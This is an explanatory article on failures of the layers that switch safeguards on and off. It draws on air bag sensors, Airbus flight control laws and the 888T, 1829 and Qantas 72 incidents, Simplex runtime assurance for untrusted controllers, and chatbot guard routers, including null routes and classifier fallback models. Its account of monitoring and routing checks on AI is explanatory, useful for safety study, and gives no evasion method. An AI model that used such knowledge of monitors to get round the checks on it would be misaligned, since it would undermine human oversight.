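# Failures of the switching layer that decides which safeguards are active

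## What the switching layer is and why its errors matter

A safeguard is a rule, device, check or model that prevents or limits a particular harm. Aircraft, chemical plants, cars and chatbots usually have several, but a safeguard that helps in one situation can be useless or dangerous in another. The system therefore needs another component, the switching layer, to decide which safeguards are active at a given moment. The switching layer may be a few lines of software, a key switch on a control panel or a trained AI model, and it can fail even when every safeguard it controls works correctly.

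A car's front passenger air bag, for example, is a safeguard that protects an adult in a crash but can injure a small child in a child seat, so many cars have a sensor in the seat. Nissan's *Owner Notification NHTSA Recall 15V-681*, a letter to car owners (NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator), explains that the system classifies the size of the passenger and turns the air bag off under some conditions. "Air bag on" and "air bag off" are modes, which are named states of the system in which a particular set of safeguards is active. A switching condition is what must be true for the system to move from one mode to another. The condition for turning the air bag off is roughly that the seat is empty or its occupant is small. The sensor and the logic behind it make up the switching layer.

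However elaborate it is, a switching layer works through the same four steps:

1. Readings go in, such as the weight on the seat.
2. The system tests a condition on those readings.
3. The result of the test selects a mode.
4. The mode fixes the set of active safeguards.

A safeguard outside the chosen mode has no effect, however good it is, so an error in any of the first three steps reaches the fourth uncorrected.

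### The same structure in four places

Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards have fly-by-wire controls: computers read the pilot's sidestick and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the control surfaces. The rules for turning stick movements into surface movements are the control laws, and these serve as modes. In normal law, according to Airbus (2023), the computers keep the aircraft within limits of speed, pitch, bank and load factor (the vertical acceleration that strains the structure). They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, since a wing at too steep an angle stalls and loses lift. A further protection adds thrust when the aircraft is short of energy. After certain failures the aircraft changes to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or to direct law, which has none. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online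 reference work on aviation safety, gives the particulars for the A330:

| Law | Examples of failures that lead to it | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | All |
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one elevator or one air-data reference; loss of the flap or slat position sensors | Load factor and bank angle protection remain. Pitch protection goes. At low speed a nose-down command and a stall warning replace automatic stall protection |
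| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data or two inertial reference units; both engines flame out | Load factor protection remains. Bank angle protection goes too, and in some cases so does protection against high speed and high angle of attack |
| Direct | Failure of all three inertial reference units or all three primary computers; faults in both elevators | None |

Below direct law, a mechanical back-up lets the pilots hold the aircraft level with the stabiliser trim and rudder pedals while they restart the computers.

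The switching layer removes protections after a failure because they depend on the same readings as everything else. A computer that limits the angle of attack based on a false reading could push the nose down in level flight. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe what replaces the protections. When all three units that measure air data and motion are available, the control laws keep the aircraft inside a safe envelope. When only one is left, the pilot must instead respond to warnings, as on a conventional aircraft. When none are left, the aircraft is in direct law.

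The A330's handling of airspeed is an example of the four steps. The computers normally use the median of three measured speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate law 2. A single bad airspeed source therefore does not take the aircraft out of normal law, which is consistent with Airbus's statement that the protections survive any single system failure. The elevator fault in SKYbrary's list is harder to reconcile with that statement, though Airbus and SKYbrary may count "system failures" differently.

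In a chemical plant, people do much of the switching. A trip is a safeguard that detects when a measurement such as pressure has passed its limit and brings the equipment to a safe state. Technicians sometimes have to disable a trip, for instance to test its sensor without stopping production. This deliberate and usually temporary disabling is called a bypass. The switching layer then includes both the key or software setting that disables the trip and the procedure for using it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects that procedure to include authorisation, recording and review. The layer's readings include what the technicians believe about the state of the plant.

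Control engineers use a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to get some benefit from software that nobody has fully tested. An advanced controller runs the machine, and a monitor tracks the machine's state. The monitor switches to a simple, proven controller while that controller can still recover the situation. The simple controller is a fallback, which is the mode, controller or model that takes over after a switch. Here the fallback is itself the safeguard, and it protects the machine only after the monitor switches to it.

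In a chatbot service, the switching layer can be a guard router, a classifier that decides which safety checks or which model a request goes to. The router in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sends each conversation to one or more specialist checks, such as those for cybersecurity or physical harm. It can also choose a null route, in which case no specialist check examines the conversation and the system labels it safe. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a router that chooses between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to the company's powerful Fable models, and that many flagged requests go to a less capable model instead. Research protocols for supervising untrusted AI models also choose how much checking to apply.

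### Misses and false alarms

A switching layer can err in two basic ways. In a miss, it fails to activate or keep a safeguard that the situation needs. In a false alarm, it switches to a stricter or reduced mode that the situation does not need.

Process engineers make a similar distinction for the safeguards themselves. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for protective systems in process plants, IEC (2003), separates dangerous failures, which can leave a protective system unable to act, from safe failures, which cannot. It also lists "nuisance failure" and "spurious trip failure" as names for a safe failure. The word "safe" is reasonable when a needless switch stops a plant and the stopped plant is harmless, but it fits poorly for an airliner, which cannot stop in mid-air and whose reduced modes remove protections. If a false alarm makes the computers leave normal law,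 the crew may fly on without automatic protection against a stall, which is the same result as a miss.

The seat sensor can produce the same double error. In 2016 Nissan recalled 3,296,947 vehicles because, according to the recall text in Justia's *NISSAN LEAF 2016*, the system might classify an adult as a child, or an occupied seat as empty, and turn the air bag off. The system would then have switched to a reduced mode unnecessarily, and the adult would have lost a safeguard needed in a crash. When NHTSA closed its analysis of 986,826 Nissan and Infiniti cars from 2013 and 2014, it had 2,948 complaints and 7,494 warranty claims on file, but only three injuries and no deaths. A wrong mode causes harm only if a crash happens while the mode lasts, so a switching layer can be wrong very often before anyone gets hurt.

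Nissan also had the opposite problem in the Sentra, where a child seat could bend the seat-belt bracket, and the system might then fail to recognise the child seat and leave the air bag on. The recall notice, *Deformed seat belt bracket affecting ocs operation*, covered 645,898 cars. This is also a miss, though an unusual one, because the child needed the air bag to be off and the danger came from a device meant to save lives. Designers of such a system cannot rely on a rule like "when in doubt, leave the safeguard on", because no setting is safer for every passenger.

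False alarms in chatbots also cause harm, though it is less physical. Anthropic describes its blocking safeguards as intentionally broad and acknowledges that they stop some harmless requests. It does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development at present, and it tells users with cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates. Some of those users are defenders looking for flaws to repair, and a needless switch to a weaker model can slow work that would have prevented harm.

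Moving the switching condition usually reduces one error but increases the other. If a car maker lowers the weight at which the air bag comes on, more small adults will have an active air bag, but so will more heavy children. To reduce both errors, the maker needs better readings or a better test, such as a sensor that recognises a child seat as well as weighing it.

### How a rare switching error can dominate the risk

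The usual measure of a safeguard's reliability is its probability of failure on demand: the chance that it does not work when the situation needs it. A "demand" is any such occasion. The figure is not constant, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry* points out, since hidden faults become more likely with time until a test reveals them and someone makes the repair. Engineers therefore work with an average. (For a safeguard that has to act continuously, or more than about once a year, HSE uses a failure rate per hour instead.)

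The following numbers are invented for illustration. A system has three safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent the harm. Each fails once in 100 demands, and their failures are independent. All three fail together once in

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 demands.

Now add a switching layer that wrongly turns off two of the three once in 1,000 demands. On those occasions everything rests on the remaining safeguard, which still fails once in 100. This path alone leads to harm once in

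1,000 × 100 = 100,000 demands,

which is ten times as often as the failure of all three safeguards by themselves. Together the two paths bring the total to about one in 91,000, or eleven times the original figure.

In symbols, let p be each safeguard's probability of failure on demand and s the probability that the switching layer wrongly turns off two of them. The chance of harm on a demand is then

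(1 − s)p³ + sp.

The second term exceeds the first when s is greater than about p². With p at one in 100, the switching layer becomes the larger source of risk if it errs more than once in 10,000 demands. If engineers improve all three safeguards to one failure in 1,000, that threshold drops to one error in a million demands. Better safeguards lower the total risk, but the switching layer then accounts for a larger share of it.

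Improving the safeguards themselves would reduce the risk very little here. Suppose the owner replaces the two switchable safeguards with perfect ones. The first term falls to zero, but the second doesn't change, because even a perfect safeguard does nothing when it is off. This removes about a tenth of the risk, whereas halving the rate of switching errors would have removed nearly half.

Ordinary records of each safeguard would also give little warning. With switching errors included, each of the two affected safeguards is out of action in about 1.1 per cent of demands instead of 1 per cent. An inspector who looked at either one alone would probably put the difference down to chance, although the risk of the whole system has risen elevenfold because switching errors disable both safeguards at once. The IEC standard calls this dependent failure, meaning a failure whose probability is not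 the simple product of the probabilities of the events that caused it. One form is common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. Two safeguards may have separate sensors, wiring and power supplies and still share a switching layer that can turn both of them off.

The example optimistically assumes that the third safeguard works as well as usual when the switching layer errs. If the conditions that cause switching errors also make the third safeguard less reliable, so that it fails once in 10 such demands, the switching path leads to harm once in 10,000 demands instead of once in 100,000.

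One switching error in 1,000 is also a high standard where a person does the switching. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly about once in 10 demands, and allows once in 100 at best, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. Those figures are for responding to a hazard, so they apply only loosely to managing a bypass. But if the switching layer in the example erred once in 100 demands, with the third safeguard back at its usual reliability, the path through the switching layer alone would lead to harm once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the three safeguards would fail together.

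## Wrong readings that put the system in the wrong mode

A switching layer can select the wrong mode by applying a sensible condition to a false reading. Designers try to prevent this by fitting several sensors and having a computer compare their readings. On the three Airbus flights described below, the comparison failed to reject false angle-of-attack values. On one flight a protection stayed off when the crew relied on it, and on the other two a protection pushed the nose down in normal flight.

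### How sensors vote

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can use the median, or middle, reading, which stays at or between the two good readings however extreme the bad one is. Engineers call this voting. The computer usually also rejects an outlier, as the A330's computers do with airspeed. The designer has to allow some difference between readings, because healthy sensors never agree exactly, and some delay before rejecting a sensor, because a gust or electrical noise can briefly disturb a healthy one.

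The median is wrong when two sensors err in the same direction. If they err in opposite directions, the correct reading lies between them and is still the median. In this example with invented numbers, a computer rejects any sensor that differs from the median by more than 2° for over a second. Sensors A and B freeze at 4° in cruise, when 4° is the true angle. The aircraft then slows, which raises the true angle.

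| True angle | A | B | C | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | All three agree, so the fault is invisible |
| 5.5° | 4° | 4° | 5.5° | 4° | C is 1.5° away, within the limit |
| 7° | 4° | 4° | 7° | 4° | C is 3° away, and after a second the computer rejects it |
| 12° | 4° | 4° | rejected | none | A and B agree perfectly and are 8° wrong |

Comparing each sensor with the mean doesn't help. In the third row the mean is 5°, so the frozen sensors are 1° away from it and the correct one is 2° away. Whenever two sensors share a value, the third is twice as far from the mean as they are, so it reaches any limit first.

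When Airbus designed the A320, it recognized that two simultaneous failures could defeat the aircraft's vote, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas 72. For the later A330 and A340, Airbus calculated the probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour, using failure analyses from the makers of the air-data units, which process the sensors' signals. On the two A320-family flights below, however, the fault was in the sensors themselves, and two of them stopped within a minute or two of each other.

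### XL Airways 888T: a protection that stayed off

On 27 November 2008 an A320 left Perpignan, France, for a check of its systems at the end of a lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigator BEA, records seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official final report says that they probably had not masked the angle-of-attack sensors properly, and that water got into at least two of them. Each sensor has a heated external vane that turns with the airflow, but the inside of the sensor is not heated, and at about 32,000 feet the water froze on the bearings.

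Angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the official findings, which describe these as normal angles for cruise. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning, and the aircraft stayed in normal law, where every protection should have been available. Even in normal law, though, high angle-of-attack protection switches on only when the measured angle passes a threshold. With two sensors stuck near 4°, slowing down could not trigger it.

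The crew then tried to test this protection. Airbus's manual for such flights sets the check at 14,000 feet and requires briefing the pilots beforehand on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. This crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet without those speeds. They had only the limits on the cockpit display, which the computers derived from the frozen sensors. As the aircraft slowed, the displayed limits fell in proportion to its speed, so the pilots could not reach the point where they expected the protection to act.

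The aircraft slowed below 107 knots, the minimum speed the protection should have maintained. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots and with the nose 18.6° up, sensor 3, which was still working, triggered a stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and it stayed there. The captain lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning. All seven people on board died.

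### Lufthansa 1829: a protection that came on in the climb

Six years later two sensors froze at almost the same angles on a Lufthansa A321, and this time the protection came on when it wasn't needed. The fault began during the climb out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014, with 109 people on board, according to the interim report by Germany's accident investigator, BFU (2015). The recorded value for sensor 1 stayed at 4.2° from 07:56, and the value for sensor 2 stayed at 4.6° from 07:57. Airbus concluded that both sensors had frozen. An examination at the manufacturer found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain it.

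The same fault had the opposite effect because the threshold for the protection falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. At first the frozen readings were below the threshold and had no effect. The threshold fell as the aircraft climbed and accelerated, and by Mach 0.675 it was 4.2°, below the 4.5° angle the computers were using. The third sensor was correct but made no difference, because the computers use only sensors 1 and 2 for this calculation unless they have rejected one of them.

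With the autopilot on, the protection would have activated only once the measured angle was a degree above the threshold. But the co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, which removed this margin, and the protection activated at once. The nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, although the co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet. About a minute after the nose began to drop, the computers rejected the third sensor's unit because its reading differed from the other two, as in the example with sensor C.

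The commander now had to keep the sidestick more than halfway back to fly level. The crew found no procedure for the situation and exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. They first switched off air-data unit 3, the healthy one, which changed nothing because the computers had already rejected it. At 08:59, about 55 minutes after the upset, they switched off unit 2. The aircraft changed to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the autopilot worked again. The crew landed safely.

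A month later Airbus warned operators that in such a case even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. It told crews to switch off two of the three air-data units. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory.

### Qantas 72: spikes that passed the filter

On Qantas 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, two of the three air-data units were right throughout, so the vote should have been easy. But for the angle of attack, the A330's computers did not use the median. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can be wrong together and outvote the one on the left. This had happened on an A340 test flight in December 1991, when the computers rejected a correct sensor 1. Airbus then redesigned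 the filter for both types. ATSB gives its logic:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computers compare all three readings. If one stays too far from the median for more than a second, they reject its air-data unit for the rest of the flight.
2. For control, they use the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limit how fast it can change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 strays too far from the median even briefly, they hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
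4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, they take one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, without limiting the change or checking the result against sensor 3. They then go back to step 2.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time that the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, so the design forced a new reading at that point. A single spike had no effect, and a lasting error led to rejection. But if one spike started a hold and another was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted the second as valid. Airbus later reproduced the first upset in a simulation:

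| Time since first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle used for control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | False spike begins | 2.3°, held |
| Before 1 s | Spike ends, too soon for rejection | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | (50.6° + 2.3°) / 2, or about 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on the rate of change, which normally keeps false values out, now slowed the return to the correct one.

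An angle of attack of 26° would mean a stall, so the computers moved the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. High angle-of-attack protection contributed 4°, and the other 6° came from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker upset followed less than three minutes later.

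A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30° the computers would have treated the angle as invalid and changed to alternate law, which has no high angle-of-attack protection. The average of an implausible 50.6° and a correct 2.3° was low enough that the computers accepted it as valid.

The filter was otherwise very effective. In 2006 the same air-data unit had apparently produced spikes for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path, and the 2008 upset was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus's engineers had considered spikes when they designed the filter, but they had never seen more than a few on any one flight.

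### What the crews could do

On XL Airways 888T the switching layer failed to activate a protection, and the crew had no obvious sign of this until they depended on it. Their best defence was to work out a minimum speed beforehand, plan to stop the check if the aircraft went below it, and leave enough height to recover. After the stall warning they still had some means of regaining control. They received a message to trim manually, but the captain did not turn the trim wheel or reduce thrust for any length of time.

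The other two crews faced false alarms, which they noticed immediately but could not easily override. The Lufthansa crew could stop the protection only by cutting off its data, which also disabled the other safeguards of normal law. The Qantas crew could do nothing during the 1.8 seconds. They had two minutes between the start of the spikes and the first upset, but the relevant fault message concerned the unit's motion data, not its air data. Eight days later, Airbus told crews to respond to that message by switching off both parts of the unit. This procedure might have allowed the Qantas crew to prevent both upsets.

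On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so no other sensor could outvote a false reading. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes what happened on Lion Air 610 in October 2018. The left sensor was giving false readings, and when the crew retracted the flaps they unknowingly armed MCAS. Pulling back on the control column normally stops a runaway trim motor, but the design disabled this cut-out while MCAS was active. The captain countered 21 activations with the trim switches before handing control to the first officer, who did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Leaving the flaps out would have kept MCAS off, but the crew did not know that MCAS existed. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302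 supposedly did know, and had been reminded how to disable it, but their aircraft also crashed five months later.

### Remedies and their false alarms

All three sensors on the Lufthansa A321 had the same part number, so conditions that froze one could well freeze another. A sensor of a different design would be less likely to fail in the same way. But readings from sensors of different designs also differ more when all of them are working properly. Even identical sensors on opposite sides of an A330 give different readings in a sideslip. The designer must either widen the permitted difference, which lets larger errors through, or accept that the computers will sometimes reject a good sensor. If they reject too many, the aircraft leaves normal law, as Air France 447 did before it crashed in 2009.

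Another remedy is to check the angle-of-attack readings against the aircraft's pitch and climb angles. With the wings level and the air still, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the climb angle. When the stall warning sounded on XL Airways 888T, the nose was 18.6° up and the aircraft was hardly climbing or descending. The true angle of attack must have been close to 20°, so even a crude check would have shown that the sensors, stuck near 4°, were wrong.

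The same check would have been difficult to apply to Lufthansa 1829. By a rough calculation from BFU's figures, the aircraft was climbing at 500 feet per minute while moving forward at about 40,000 feet per minute, a climb angle of 0.7°. With the nose 4.5° up, the true angle of attack was about 3.8°, only 0.7° below the value in the computers. An updraught of 10 feet per second would produce a larger discrepancy, so ordinary turbulence would also trigger a check strict enough to catch the fault.

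The XL Airways aircraft had a physical check. One computer estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The mismatch produced a message to check the weight, but according to the findings in Albright, the crew did not notice it.

For the A330, the ATSB lists several checks that might have stopped the Qantas spikes, including a limit on the range of each reading. Such a limit should cause few false alarms, since an airliner's angle of attack never comes near 50° in normal flight. Airbus chose to remove the 1.2-second hold and to add a monitor that rejects an air-data unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack readings oscillate. The new software also suppresses stall warnings based on a rejected unit's data. This spares the crew false warnings, but it could silence a true one if the computers reject the wrong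 unit. On XL Airways 888T, the only true warning came from the sensor that disagreed with the other two.

Even rare false alarms add up over a large fleet. Suppose a new check wrongly rejects a healthy unit once in 100,000 flight hours. Over 28 million flight hours, it would make 280 wrong rejections to prevent a fault that caused one accident in that time. Most of those rejections would be harmless, but each would leave the aircraft with one unit fewer. A research project for EASA on detecting simultaneous sensor faults therefore requires any new design to raise no alarm when there is no fault, and proposes testing this on real flight data.

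The computers can also alert the crew when the sensors disagree. On the A330, the pilots got no message when the vote rejected a sensor. On Lufthansa 1829, a fault message wrongly identified sensor 3, the correct one, as faulty, and the technicians first suggested switching off that sensor's unit if necessary. When two sensors may be wrong, a message that only reports a disagreement would be safer, though the crew would have to work out which sensors to trust.

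In one incident that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated, higher-priority engine alerts pushed an air data disagreement alert off the screen. By the time the crew dealt with it, the airspeeds agreed again, so they concluded that the angle-of-attack readings were at fault. The procedure for that fault included a caution about false stall warnings, and when a stall warning sounded on the approach, the crew assumed it was false.

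## Deciding when to hand over to a safe controller

Even with correct readings, a switching layer can cause an accident by switching too late. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor called the decision module checks the system at fixed intervals and can replace an advanced controller with a simple, proven one, called the baseline controller. The advanced controller may be a neural network or another company's software. The baseline controller need not be able to finish the job. In a car, it might only brake. Simplex gives engineers a way to work out the last safe moment to switch and, under certain assumptions, to prove that the switch never comes later.

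Engineers first used the arrangement to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to learned controllers. Methods like this, which monitor a running system and step in when necessary, are generally called runtime assurance.

Moving things take time to stop or turn, so the decision module must hand over before the system is about to become unsafe. To do this, it needs the recoverable set, the set of all states from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. A car heading towards a wall 20 m away at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is already outside the recoverable set if it needs 25 m to stop. The module should therefore hand over immediately if the system could leave the recoverable set before the next check.

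### A braking example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its baseline controller brakes at 8 m/s². It stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and until the next check the advanced controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the following happens before the brakes come on:

- The car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.0 m.
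- Its speed rises to 20.3 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 20.3² / (2 × 8) = 25.8 m to stop.

The handover must therefore come at about 27.8 m. For speed v, interval T, acceleration a and braking b, the distance is

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

The extra 2.8 m allows for the worst that the advanced controller could do between checks. A decision module that sees each command before it takes effect can use a smaller margin. If the advanced controller commands a constant speed, 27 m is enough, and if it commands full braking, 25 m is enough.

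The guarantee is only as good as the numbers in the formula. Suppose the reading is 0.2 seconds old when the module uses it, or the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s²:

| Conditions | Handover needed at | Speed at the obstacle if handover comes at 27.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 27.8 m | Stops just in time |
| Reading 0.2 s old | 33.4 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Wet road | 43.2 m | 12.4 m/s |
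| Both | 49.8 m | 14.8 m/s |

In the last three rows, the decision module follows its rule exactly and the car still crashes. Setting the threshold at 49.8 m would cover both problems, but on a dry road with fresh readings the baseline controller would then brake 22 m too early, often when the advanced controller was about to slow down anyway.

### The proof and its assumptions

The proof is by induction over the checks. Suppose the system is in the recoverable set at one check. The module leaves the advanced controller in charge only if nothing that controller can do before the next check would make the system unsafe or unrecoverable. If the baseline controller takes over, it starts from a recoverable state, so it can keep the system safe. Either way, the system is still safe and recoverable at the next check, where the same argument applies.

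Nothing here depends on how the advanced controller works, which is why the method appeals to people who want to use neural networks. But the proof needs all of the following:

1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
2. The baseline controller really can keep the system safe from every state in that set.
3. The model of the system is accurate, or errs on the cautious side. The wet road breaks this assumption.
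4. The readings are accurate and recent, within known limits.
5. The advanced controller's commands stay within the assumed range, such as 3 m/s² of acceleration.
6. The decision module runs at every interval, and the baseline controller starts on time after a switch.
7. The decision module's software applies the rule correctly, and the advanced controller cannot interfere with it, for instance by crashing a computer that they share.
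8. The definition of "safe" covers the harm that matters. A rule about hitting the obstacle ahead does not consider the lorry behind.

The second assumption takes a lot of work to establish. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, criticize the original work on Simplex and many recent papers for taking a verified baseline controller and a correct switching logic as given. The fourth assumption is hard to meet when a learned component, such as a vision system, supplies the readings. Adding more copies of that component may not help, because learned components often share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the architecture to perception as well as control.

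### Starting on time and handing back

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework for robots. Its compiler generates the decision module. Its switching rule looks two intervals ahead because the baseline controller may not run until one interval after the switch. In the braking example, this would move the handover from 27.8 m to 30.6 m.

A SOTER module returns control to the advanced controller only when the system is in a smaller, "safer" set, from which no command could take it out of the recoverable set within two intervals. This prevents the module from handing back control and immediately having to take over again. The programmer must also show that the baseline controller will eventually bring the system into the smaller set. Safety doesn't require this, but without it a single handover could leave the baseline controller in charge for good.

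The same logic works for quantities that change slowly, such as a drone's battery charge. Here the baseline controller is a planner that lands the drone. It takes over if the drone, after using as much charge as it could in two intervals, would have too little left to land from its maximum height. It hands back control only when the charge is above 85 per cent.

A drone took 10 seconds to fly a short test course with the advanced controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the baseline controller alone. Using the advanced controller alone sometimes led to collisions. Desai and colleagues then ran a simulated drone for 104 hours over about 1,500 km. In 109 cases, the baseline controller took control and avoided a potential failure. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time.

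The drone nevertheless crashed 34 times. In every case the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the baseline controller soon enough, which violated the sixth assumption. If these crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, about one handover in four failed. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

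### How to avoid unnecessary handovers

A decision module that always chose the baseline controller would be safe but useless. False alarms arise mainly because engineers can rarely compute the recoverable set exactly. They use a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable, and the module hands over whenever the system might leave that smaller set, even if the baseline controller could have recovered from outside it.

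None of the papers on the main variants counts false alarms directly. Doing so would require replaying each handover to find out whether the system would otherwise have become unrecoverable. But some of their measurements give an idea of the size of the problem.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents Barrier-based Simplex, which describes the edge of the set with a formula called a barrier certificate. This function of the system's state is negative in every unsafe state, and once it is positive, it stays positive for as long as the baseline controller is in charge. The decision module estimates what the function's value will be one interval later if the proposed command goes ahead, and subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate. It hands over to the baseline controller if the result is zero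 or less, or if the system might leave the range of states for which the error limit is valid.

This calculation is quick enough for a module that checks every 3.2 milliseconds, the interval used in a simulation of solar panels on a small power grid. To find out how cautious the rule was, Damare and colleagues used a controller that only raised the voltage. On average, the module handed over after 127.4 steps, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have passed the limit at 130.2. The baseline controller may have needed part of that time.

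A trained neural controller caused no handovers in 100 ordinary runs on each of three versions of the grid. Damare and colleagues also searched for states in which small changes to the controller's inputs would make it fail, and found 19 after trying 100,000 starting states for each version. All 19 led to a violation when the neural controller ran alone, and none did with the decision module. But the proof covers an idealised model of the grid without noise, which the researchers left to future work.

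Maderbacher and colleagues instead start with a small set of states and enlarge it while the system runs. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the system outside the set, the program tries to prove that the baseline controller could recover from the new state, which they call a proof on demand. If the proof succeeds, the advanced controller stays in charge and the set grows. If it fails, the program can look for a sequence of commands that leads back into the set, check it and add it to the baseline controller. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

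They tested proofs on demand with a simulated racing car over 15,000 control cycles. To make each proof more useful later, the program tried to cover a block of states around the new one, and the size of the block mattered:

| Block size | Times the baseline controller took over | Times the set grew |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

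A large block is more likely to include a state from which the baseline controller cannot recover, and then the whole proof fails. The car and the baseline controller were the same throughout, so most of the 145 extra takeovers in the last row were probably false alarms. Some of the 123 takeovers in the first row may also have been false alarms.

The drawback is computing time. An ordinary check takes about 10 milliseconds, but a proof on demand can take up to a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m. Maderbacher and colleagues accept that many systems will have to hand over first and add the proof to the set afterwards. Finding new command sequences is even slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so they recommend finding the sequences in a simulator before anyone uses the real system.

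Black-Box Simplex needs neither the recoverable set nor the proved baseline controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the baseline controller proposes a complete plan at every step, beginning with the advanced controller's command. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which combine software and machinery.) For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. The decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and lets the command through. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

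So the baseline controller can be wrong without endangering the system. The proof instead requires a safe plan at the start, a decision module that accepts only safe plans, and an accurate model. Each plan must also end in behavior that stays safe indefinitely, such as vehicles standing still or flying away from each other.

Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the module never overrides an advanced controller whose commands are all recoverable, provided that the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the module accepts every safe plan. Real planners sometimes miss safe plans. When 12 simulated robots crossed a circle, the module rejected 10 plans, and some of the rejected commands may have been recoverable even though the planner found no safe way to continue. The robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

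In a test with simulated F-16 aircraft, neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for drones kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart when used alone. When Black-Box Simplex used the same networks as its baseline controller, it let the aircraft come within 1,600 feet of one another, close to the limit of 1,500, because it interfered much less with their routes. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart.

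### NASA's machine-checked framework

People make mistakes in long proofs, so researchers at NASA have put the general argument for Simplex into PVS, a program that checks every step. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, published in 2024, prove that the whole system is safe if the user can show three things:

1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the condition for keeping the advanced controller in charge holds or the baseline controller can take over safely.
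2. While the advanced controller runs, with no more than a set time between checks, the system stays safe. If the condition stops holding, the baseline controller can still take over safely.
3. From any state in which it can take over, the baseline controller keeps the system safe.

The framework leaves the hardest work to the user, who must supply a model of the system, the safety requirement, the switching condition, a description of the states in which the baseline controller can take over, and the maximum time between checks. The user must then prove the three statements with help from PVS. The advanced controller can remain a black box, apart from limits such as its maximum acceleration.

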